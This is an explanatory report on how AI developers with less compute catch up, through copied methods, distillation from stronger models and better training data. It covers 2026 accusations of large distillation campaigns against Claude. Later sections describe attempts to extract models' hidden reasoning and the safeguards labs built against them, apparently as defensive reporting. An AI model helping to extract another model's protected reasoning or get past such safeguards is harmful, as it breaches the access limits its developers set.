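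RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2, scoring about 80% on a standard measure of how well a predicted shape fits the real one, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half of what AlphaFold 2 used, so some of the gap in accuracy may be due to compute rather than missing knowledge. DeepMind published its own paper on 15 July 2021, the same day as the academics, and disclosed the details they had spent seven months trying to work out.

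If efficiency improves tenfold a year, adding four to seven months to the waiting times calculated earlier would mean that a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute waits about 1.3 to 1.6 years instead of 1.0. But people remember o1 and AlphaFold 2 partly because followers succeeded in rebuilding them, and a list of such cases would leave out methods that nobody rebuilt. The leaders had also announced both results and described the general approach. Competitors have much less to work from when a company quietly uses a method to make its training cheaper.

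### How much of the advantage is private?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure private advantages across the whole industry. The three MIT researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's training compute and recorded its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then fitted this equation:

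ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is training compute. The term δ represents progress shared by all developers and depends on the period in which the model came out. The term ν represents each developer's "secret sauce", and ε is the remainder for the individual model. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, used because a score cannot exceed 100%.

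The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.789. An advantage of δ from another term is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). For shared progress, δ is 0.692 between the first period (late 2022 to late 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025), which gives a factor of about 7.5. A developer in the last period needed about 7.5 times less compute than one in the first to get the same score.

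Almost all of that gain appears by the middle period, when δ was 0.702. For the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives only about 2.2×, statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The 7.5× figure therefore depends heavily on models from smaller developers, many of which are adapted from other companies' open-weight models. On the study's main leaderboard, 770 of the models trace back to 211 base models.

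The private advantages were larger. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of the same compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. Applying the formula to the published coefficients gives an advantage of about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 times for Anthropic, but the margins of error are wide enough to include no advantage. Efficiency also varied a lot among models from the same major developer. After adjusting for developer and date, the most efficient tenth of models got at least 41 times as much out of their compute as the least efficient tenth.

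"Secret sauce" is a misleading name for some of what the developer term covers. The term includes any consistent difference between companies, such as good data, tuning for this type of test, and training on a stronger model's outputs, none of which has to be secret. When a company trains on a stronger model's outputs, the equation does not count the stronger model's compute. The developer term partly addresses Whitfill's objection that some laboratories have better methods than others in the same year, but only if a company's advantage stays the same over time.

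### Frontier models and small models

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain why the best score rose from 30.2% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and why the compute that major developers needed to score at least 15% fell. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with about 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 10^21.4 FLOP, about 50 times less. The table gives the contributions to each change, measured in log-odds, which do not add up exactly because of rounding.

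| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the gain from compute was larger than the total improvement. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the researchers summarise as 80–90%. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without superior access to compute.

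This result depends on GPT-4.5's training compute, which outsiders had to estimate. The study puts it at about 10^27.6 FLOP, 5,000 times the figure for Llama 2 70B. The individual model's contribution is −1.3 because Llama 2 70B scored better than the equation predicts and GPT-4.5 scored worse. By the published coefficients, Llama 2 70B performed as if it had been trained with about 13 times as much compute, and GPT-4.5 as if it had been trained with about a quarter as much. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but if the compute estimate is too high, the equation attributes too much of the improvement to compute. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the most speculative estimates, compute was still the main driver of frontier progress.

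The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't cover the compute they use while answering. When these models were added, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor. The conclusion therefore applies best to the kind of model that developers mostly built before 2025.

Among small models, shared progress and the developer's own advantage contributed about equally. A follower with only the shared methods would have needed roughly 7.5 times less compute, rather than 50 times less. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and using the original to help retrain the smaller one, and the 50-fold figure does not seem to count the compute used to train the larger model.

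The paper also gives a fall of about 8,000-fold when it includes small developers. This figure needs much more caution because the researchers describe it as an unreported result and do not name the model behind it. It is also the minimum across hundreds of models, so one wrong compute estimate or one model trained specifically for the test could determine it.

The 8,000-fold fall in training compute probably omits the compute of a larger model from which the smaller one got its ability. If the starting point is Flan-UL2, the fall leaves roughly 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than the transformer's inventors used for their experiments in 2017. A model with a billion parameters would reach that total after 2.6 billion tokens of text, whereas V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion. Small developers can also build on larger models in this way, but the figure isn't the saving available to someone training from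 scratch.

### Less openness at the frontier

Leading companies now publish much less about their methods than they did when OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail. Most frontier developers have also disclosed little about how they train reasoning models. DeepSeek is the main exception, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. OpenAI did reveal that it used ten times as much compute to train o3 to reason as it had used for the earlier o1, but it gave neither amount.

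Some Chinese developers instead became more open after R1. ChinaTalk reports that nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open and that the companies became much less secretive when promoting their models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

This openness could end, because companies change their strategies. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its Qwen models but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in a July 2024 essay, but by April 2026, Epoch AI described the company as backing away from that position. Its next generation of models would reportedly be closed at first, with open versions planned for later. In August 2026, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer, the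 Hindustan Times reported.

Secrecy affects followers differently depending on their resources. DeepSeek could rebuild o1's method from a short announcement because it already had a strong base model, experienced researchers and enough chips to try several approaches. University groups reproduced parts of the method only after DeepSeek published it. They therefore depend more on companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publishing their work than on the leaders doing so. If those companies also stopped publishing, a well-funded follower might be delayed by some months, while a university group might lose access to such methods altogether.

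### Why copying need not close the gap

Even if followers could copy methods freely, they would still have fewer chips. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute and methods that are three times as efficient, a combined advantage of 30×. If the follower learned all of those methods, the leader's advantage would fall to 10×, and copying could not reduce it further.

Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers much more than leaders, because leaders copy too. They can adopt GRPO and hire DeepSeek's researchers, for example. Many leading companies are also in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ideas may spread between them more easily than to distant competitors. Economists have found that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI accepts that this finding is not directly comparable, but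 the effect does not appear large enough to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

Copying also takes time even when the method is known. If a follower needs three months for a new training run, and methods improve threefold a year, the leader's methods will be about 1.3 times as efficient by the end of the run as they were at the start. At tenfold a year, the factor is 1.8. The follower also has to find out which details matter, as DeepSeek did through its failed attempts.

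A weakness of this argument is that leaders know more unpublished methods than followers do, so a leak or a successful reconstruction usually helps the follower more. Epoch AI treats reasoning models as a possible exception to its own view, since DeepSeek roughly matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the compute. But OpenAI could apply far more compute to the same idea, and had already done so with o3 by the time DeepSeek caught up to o1.

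## How much does training on a stronger model's outputs save?

A follower that copies a method still has to do all the training computation itself. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Because those outputs carry some of what the teacher learned, the follower also benefits from computation that another developer has already done.

### What a student can learn from

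In the classic method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives a probability of 0.90 to Canberra, 0.07 to Sydney and 0.03 to Melbourne. At each position in the text, the developer adjusts the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible words. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. From this one example, the student can learn that Canberra is the best answer, that Sydney is a likelier mistake than Melbourne, and how confident the teacher is.

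A student that sees only the teacher's written answer learns less from each example. The answer is usually Canberra, in which case the loss is −ln q(Canberra). Over many answers sampled from the teacher, the average loss equals the one above, because each word w appears with probability p(w). A student can therefore learn the same thing from text alone, but it needs many more examples because Sydney would appear in only about seven of every hundred answers.

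The best-known success of classic distillation is DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019. It kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT on tests of language understanding, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. A developer that wants to copy a closed product can't expect the same saving. Hugging Face could see BERT's full output probabilities, and it built DistilBERT from half of BERT's layers, so part of the training was already done. The 3% also excludes the compute used to train BERT.

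Outsiders can't see a closed model's probabilities, so they train on text that it wrote. Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the open Olmo 3 models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is better described as synthetic data, or training text produced by a model. The text may be a final answer or a chain of thought, which OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes as especially valuable because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

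A teacher model can also score the student's answers, or explain which of two is better, and the developer uses the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student still has to write every answer itself. This grading is most useful for tasks such as report writing, where a simple program can't check the answer as it can for the mathematics problems used in DeepSeek's training of R1.

| Teacher's output | Does a closed product provide it? |
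|---|---|
| Full probabilities | No |
| Final answers and use of software tools | Yes |
| Chain of thought | Usually only a summary |
| Judgments of other models' answers | Yes |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. OpenAI tightened its usage policies on 20 November 2026, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Customers who want to build a substitute for OpenAI's models may not use those models to write training data, grade answers or filter data, and nobody may try to extract the models' hidden reasoning.

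### Style and ability

Early models trained to imitate a stronger model seemed better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. People who compared the answers rated the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT. But on more targeted tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap between the original open model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training text covered heavily. The imitations had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

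Later work showed that student models can learn more from answers that explain their steps. Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) trained Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, on millions of such answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored more than twice as high as Vicuna, an earlier imitation model of the same size, and about as high as ChatGPT, but lower than GPT-4.

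DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, on about 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. The examples averaged roughly 5,000 tokens, for a total of about 4 billion. That is about 27 times as many tokens as in the largest dataset in the 2023 imitation study. The table gives the scores Epoch AI collected for R1 and the Qwen models trained on its outputs. Sizes are in active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token.

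| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Smaller students score lower, and the drop is much larger on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on MATH, a set of competition problems. The student with 7 billion parameters was within 5 points of R1 on MATH and 22 points behind on GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The largest student kept about 80% of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA, and the smallest kept 19%. Science questions require many stored facts, and a small model can probably store fewer of them.

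These scores don't show how much each student learned from R1, since Alibaba's base models could already solve many of the problems. For a more useful comparison, DeepSeek's paper on R1 also reports results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher. That model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, compared with 72.6% and 62.1% for the one that learned from R1's outputs. At that size, imitating R1 worked better than the training method that had produced R1.

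Imitation was also cheap. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D. At the chip speeds and prices used earlier, eight H100s would finish in about four and a half days for around $1,700. A university group could afford that, but only because Alibaba had already pre-trained the student and DeepSeek had already trained the teacher.

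### Why Epoch AI expects a several-fold saving

Epoch AI asked how much compute distillation can save if the student must keep roughly 95% of the teacher's performance across a broad range of tests. For the students distilled from R1, the savings depended on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. A developer that wants one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one that wants a general-purpose model.

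For broader abilities, Epoch AI relies on two other cases. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers also made changes other than distillation, so distillation saved them at most a factor of six. OpenAI's "mini" models run so fast that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, particularly tests of factual recall.

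Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but does not close it. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. One case saves tokens and the other saves parameters, and either would cut compute by the same factor only if the other quantity stayed the same. OpenAI had full access to its own teachers, so an outsider who sees only a teacher's text would probably save less than the mini models suggest.

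A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 3.3 times the compute it has after a threefold saving, or twice what it has after a fivefold saving. If better methods cut the compute requirement threefold a year, the wait to close the gap would fall from 2.1 years to about 1.1 years with the threefold saving, or 0.6 years with the fivefold saving. Applying the same adjustment to Scher's faster catch-up rates would count the benefit of distillation twice, because some of the models that set his trend lines were distilled.

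Lambert argues that distillation also lets a company with more money than chips use computing power it could not buy as hardware, by paying for a closed model's outputs. The company avoids the risk of committing to a large cluster because it pays only for what it uses. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens used to train the models distilled from R1 would cost $40,000. A dataset of 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million, less than 1% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

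### What the student's developer still has to do

Distillation requires a teacher model that somebody else has already trained, so it mostly helps a developer reach a level that already exists. Students sometimes overtake their teachers, though. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's medium-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. He considers it unlikely, but not impossible, that an outside developer could pass the frontier this way. Unlike Anthropic, an outsider has to wait until a model is released before distilling from it.

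Using the outputs well also takes research. Lambert reports many cases where training on a particular teacher's text unexpectedly made the student worse, so developers have to work out which outputs to collect and how to combine them with their other training data. Many use a stronger model mainly to clean and rewrite data they already have. The gains also vary greatly from skill to skill, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks their developers targeted than on other tasks. A later section covers their results on private tests.

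Reinforcement learning is the largest cost that training on a stronger model's outputs cannot remove. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's attempts would not show it where its own approach goes wrong. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. The developer also has to build environments for the model to practise in, such as test suites for programming tasks. Lambert argues that distilling from a stronger model has become harder now that the best models need large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thinks that distillation certainly helps with reasoning but is unlikely to fully explain how models acquire it.

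A student model's ability depends partly on its developer's own chips, as well as on how many of the stronger model's outputs the developer obtains. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up, makes the same point. A university group may get a useful reasoning model by downloading a base model and spending a few thousand dollars on training. To match a frontier model across many kinds of work, a company would need a strong base model and a large reinforcement learning programme of its own.

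### Accusations against Chinese developers

Whether Chinese companies have relied on distillation from American models became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, attributed the activity to them "with high confidence" based on technical records and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners.

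The table adds a rough size for each dataset, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, and politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and vision |
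| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding and tool use by AI agents |

Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next large model. They number less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1. He thought the data the other two companies collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team used a 20-billion-token dataset for a similar stage of training. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which suggests that having the strongest available teacher mattered to the company.

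Anthropic argued that outsiders had wrongly taken rapid Chinese progress as evidence that export controls were failing, when the progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, which it believes strengthens the case for controls. The figures measure how much text the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Anthropic also sells a competing product and has long supported export controls. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in the companies' post-training, although he considers Anthropic's concern fair.

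The US government soon took up the accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that the campaigns dated from "at least late 2024" and took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation*.

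The agencies also made the stronger claim that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns showed distillation to be the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Scale alone does not show this, because developers everywhere produce very large amounts of synthetic data, and a company can buy a great deal of text without depending on it. The companies have also published methods of their own, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, and spending accounts for MiniMax and Zhipu show that both used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs.

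DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on the advisory. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of double standards, saying some American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. It promised countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

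The two sides are partly arguing about different things. American officials and companies mostly accept distillation as a normal technique, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The Americans object to unauthorised, large-scale collection of outputs from someone else's model. The Chinese ministry defended the technique in general, which leaves open whether particular companies broke their contracts or American law.

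### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November). Chinese companies had developed software to automate distillation and employed specialists to prepare the training material.

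Most of the examples are modest in scale. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 bilingual examples, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a smaller OpenAI model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, so that a smaller model could learn to organise such work.

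These papers show that the practice is common and that researchers discussed it openly. They are weak evidence about the best Chinese models, since a project with 10,750 examples is far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges, and Reuters noted that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can pay once for an answer to a difficult question and then train on it repeatedly.

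Reuters also reported that at talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that collecting outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and said they were open to acting against genuine theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official. The same official said Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other reasons.

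If the saving is several-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, distillation would be one of the most valuable advantages open to a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, but that developer would still need other savings to match them. The estimate rests on too few cases to show whether distillation contributed more than everything else combined.

Reuters describes distillation itself as legal, so the dispute is over contracts, unauthorised access and possible theft of trade secrets. The US government has also threatened measures that do not require a court ruling. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting would be "on the table" if covert campaigns amounted to theft. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI supports legislation that would let the US government identify and penalise foreign organisations that extract capabilities.

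Beijing encourages distillation as a way to put smaller and cheaper models into factories, and eight government agencies included support for it in a policy package in January. Reuters found no government document that tells companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers had asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

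### What hidden reasoning is worth to a student

Leading companies are trying to make their models less useful for training other models, mainly by hiding the chain of thought. OpenAI measured the effect of hiding it in an internal study, which 日本時事新聞 reported. Researchers trained two copies of the same pre-trained model on programming and defensive cybersecurity work done by a teacher model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. One copy learned from what an ordinary customer sees, including a summary of the reasoning. The other also learned from the teacher's full reasoning.

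The researchers then gave both students a small amount of reinforcement learning and tested them on SEC-bench Pro, a cybersecurity test, and ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software weaknesses. The table gives the students' scores when they could use the most computation for their answers, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Test | Stage | Student with summaries | Student with full reasoning |
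|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student trained on the full reasoning finished 8 to 10 points ahead of the student that saw only summaries. But the student with summaries gained even more from its own reinforcement learning, and finished well above where the other had started that stage. A developer that can run reinforcement learning could therefore make up for much of what a company hides, while a small group that can only imitate would lose more. On SEC-bench Pro, for example, the student with summaries could do almost nothing before reinforcement learning.

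The advantage also disappeared when the students had less computation for their answers. With about 16,000 tokens, the student with summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the other scored 13.6%. OpenAI still concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit how much capability transfers, and plans to repeat the test with other students and training procedures. Both students learned from the teacher, so the comparison doesn't measure how well the same model would have done without a teacher.

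### Can owners close the route?

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning, and the company estimated that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model.

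Even a large reduction may leave a developer with enough text. If a company had been collecting 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice the amount used to train the smaller models distilled from R1. A 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which is probably too little to teach a broad range of skills but might be enough for a narrow one. The quality of the text also matters, but a company that can no longer see the stronger model's reasoning can still train on its answers.

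OpenAI reported a steeper fall on a different measure. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover the model's reasoning about an earlier question. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The two models differ in more than their safeguards, so the safeguards may not account for the whole drop. No outside group has confirmed either company's figures, and the people trying to extract reasoning will adapt.

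The safeguards also burden the companies and their customers. Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Some of OpenAI's customers have to redesign their software, or the new models may discard earlier reasoning and have to work through a problem again, which costs more and can make the answers worse.

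A company can go further and withhold its strongest model from the public, which delays any developer that needs that model as a teacher for as long as it does so. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks by seven China-based laboratories since its February disclosure, and that they had targeted its generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. This fits the idea that restricted models are harder to distil.

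The company would also lose the income from selling access. Lambert considers selling access so fundamental to the business that no leading laboratory is likely to give it up soon. He thinks fully preventing distillation is almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would have much more effect.

Hidden reasoning and restricted release don't affect open-weight teachers. Anyone can download R1, read its full chain of thought and see its probabilities, so even classic distillation is possible. A university group that learns from R1 or a newer open-weight model would lose little if closed models became useless as teachers. Companies just behind the frontier, such as MiniMax and Moonshot AI, would lose the most, because their own models are already close to the best open-weight ones and they can learn much more from a stronger closed model.

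## How much do curated and synthetic data save?

A developer can also save compute by improving its training text, with or without a stronger model's help. If better text lets a model of the same size reach the same ability with half as many tokens, training takes half the compute.

### How developers prepare training text

Most companies keep their data curation secret, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published the whole process for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam, adult sites, very short or repetitive pages and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, near-copies and passages that recurred across pages, such as headers and footers, which left 9.7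 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number. Removing duplicates saves compute because a model gains less and less from text it has already processed a few times.

The team next had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. It sorted the web pages into 24 topics and trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures. It used their results to predict how any mixture would affect performance on each task, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. The team's rule of thumb calls for about 120 tiny models for 24 topics. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training them would take about 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP in total, or roughly $150 at the chip prices used earlier. The chosen mixture had much more science and software text than the web does. In a test on models with 1 billion parameters, it worsened performance on only 13 of 54 tasks,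 each by a small amount.

After removing duplicates, the team repeated some text. In one test, it built a 250-billion-token dataset from a pool of 1 trillion tokens. Repeating the best 5% of the pool several times and filling the rest of the dataset with single copies of other text worked better than taking the best quarter of the pool.

A model can also rewrite web text as clearer explanations or question-and-answer pairs, or write new training material. Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known early example. The first, released in 2023, had 1.3 billion parameters and learned to write Python code from about 6 billion tokens of filtered text and 1 billion tokens of textbook-style material that GPT-3.5 had written.

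The Olmo team kept material of this kind out of pre-training, partly because it has an outsized effect on benchmark scores and would have made other sources harder to compare, and used it in a short later stage called midtraining. By the team's labels, about 58% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens were synthetic. Those synthetic tokens made up only about 1% of all the text the base model learned from.

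| Technique | How it saves compute | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | No training steps go to spam or broken pages | Running simple classifiers over the whole archive |
| Deduplication | No training steps go to accidental repeats | Comparing billions of documents with each other |
| Choosing the mix | More of the text is relevant to the skills the developer wants | Training many tiny models |
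| Rewriting | Each token teaches more | A model has to read and rewrite every page |
| Generating new text | The model practises skills that the web covers thinly | A model has to write the text, and someone has to check that it helps |

### Experiments that change only the data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the most direct test so far. They took one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text with equal amounts of compute, up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, rather than on loss, because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict.

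At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0× (1.51× a year), and six years of better model recipes cut it by 3.7× (1.24× a year). These gains overlap, so the measured joint gain is 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, rather than the 44× that multiplying them would give. If all three figures start from the same 2019 baseline, a developer that already had the 2025 recipe would cut its compute by about 4× by switching to the 2025 data, while one that already had the data would cut it by only about 1.25× by switching to the newer recipe.

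A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would wait about five years if efficiency improved only 1.57× a year, compared with 2.1 years at the threefold rate. The experiment probably understates total progress, because it was small and did not test synthetic text, expert-written data or post-training. The data gain also depends on the benchmarks. The Pile, which adds patents, legal opinions and medical papers to web text, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with simple questions in English.

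There is less evidence at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that keeps the training recipe fixed and varies only the text. The project claims a tenfold gain for its own dataset, but most older web datasets were within 3× of each other in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Gundlach's team therefore estimated the gain from data selection at 3× or less. It called this estimate highly uncertain and ran no dataset experiments. Because the 3× limit is based on differences among older datasets, a newer one could save more, and the team names UltraFineWeb as a possible example.

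The comparison of GPT-2 and nanochat gives a similar result. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the roughly hundredfold saving that remains after accounting for cheaper hardware into about 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from faster code and 8× from better data. These are guesses, but the 8× is not far from the 12× that Patel and Han later measured for a similar change in training text.

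Synthetic data has a more mixed record in controlled tests. Ettinger and colleagues tested many candidate datasets by training a model further on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing it with a model that received 10 billion tokens of web text. Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions raised the score on MMLU, a broad academic test, by 3 points. But of five kinds of synthetic text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, only the question-and-answer pairs helped, and the other four did worse than ordinary web text.

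### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. They typically subtract the growth in compute from total progress and call the remainder algorithmic. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which is far more capable than Meta's older Llama 2, although he considers their designs and training set-ups practically identical. He attributes the difference to larger datasets that closely match the skills people test.

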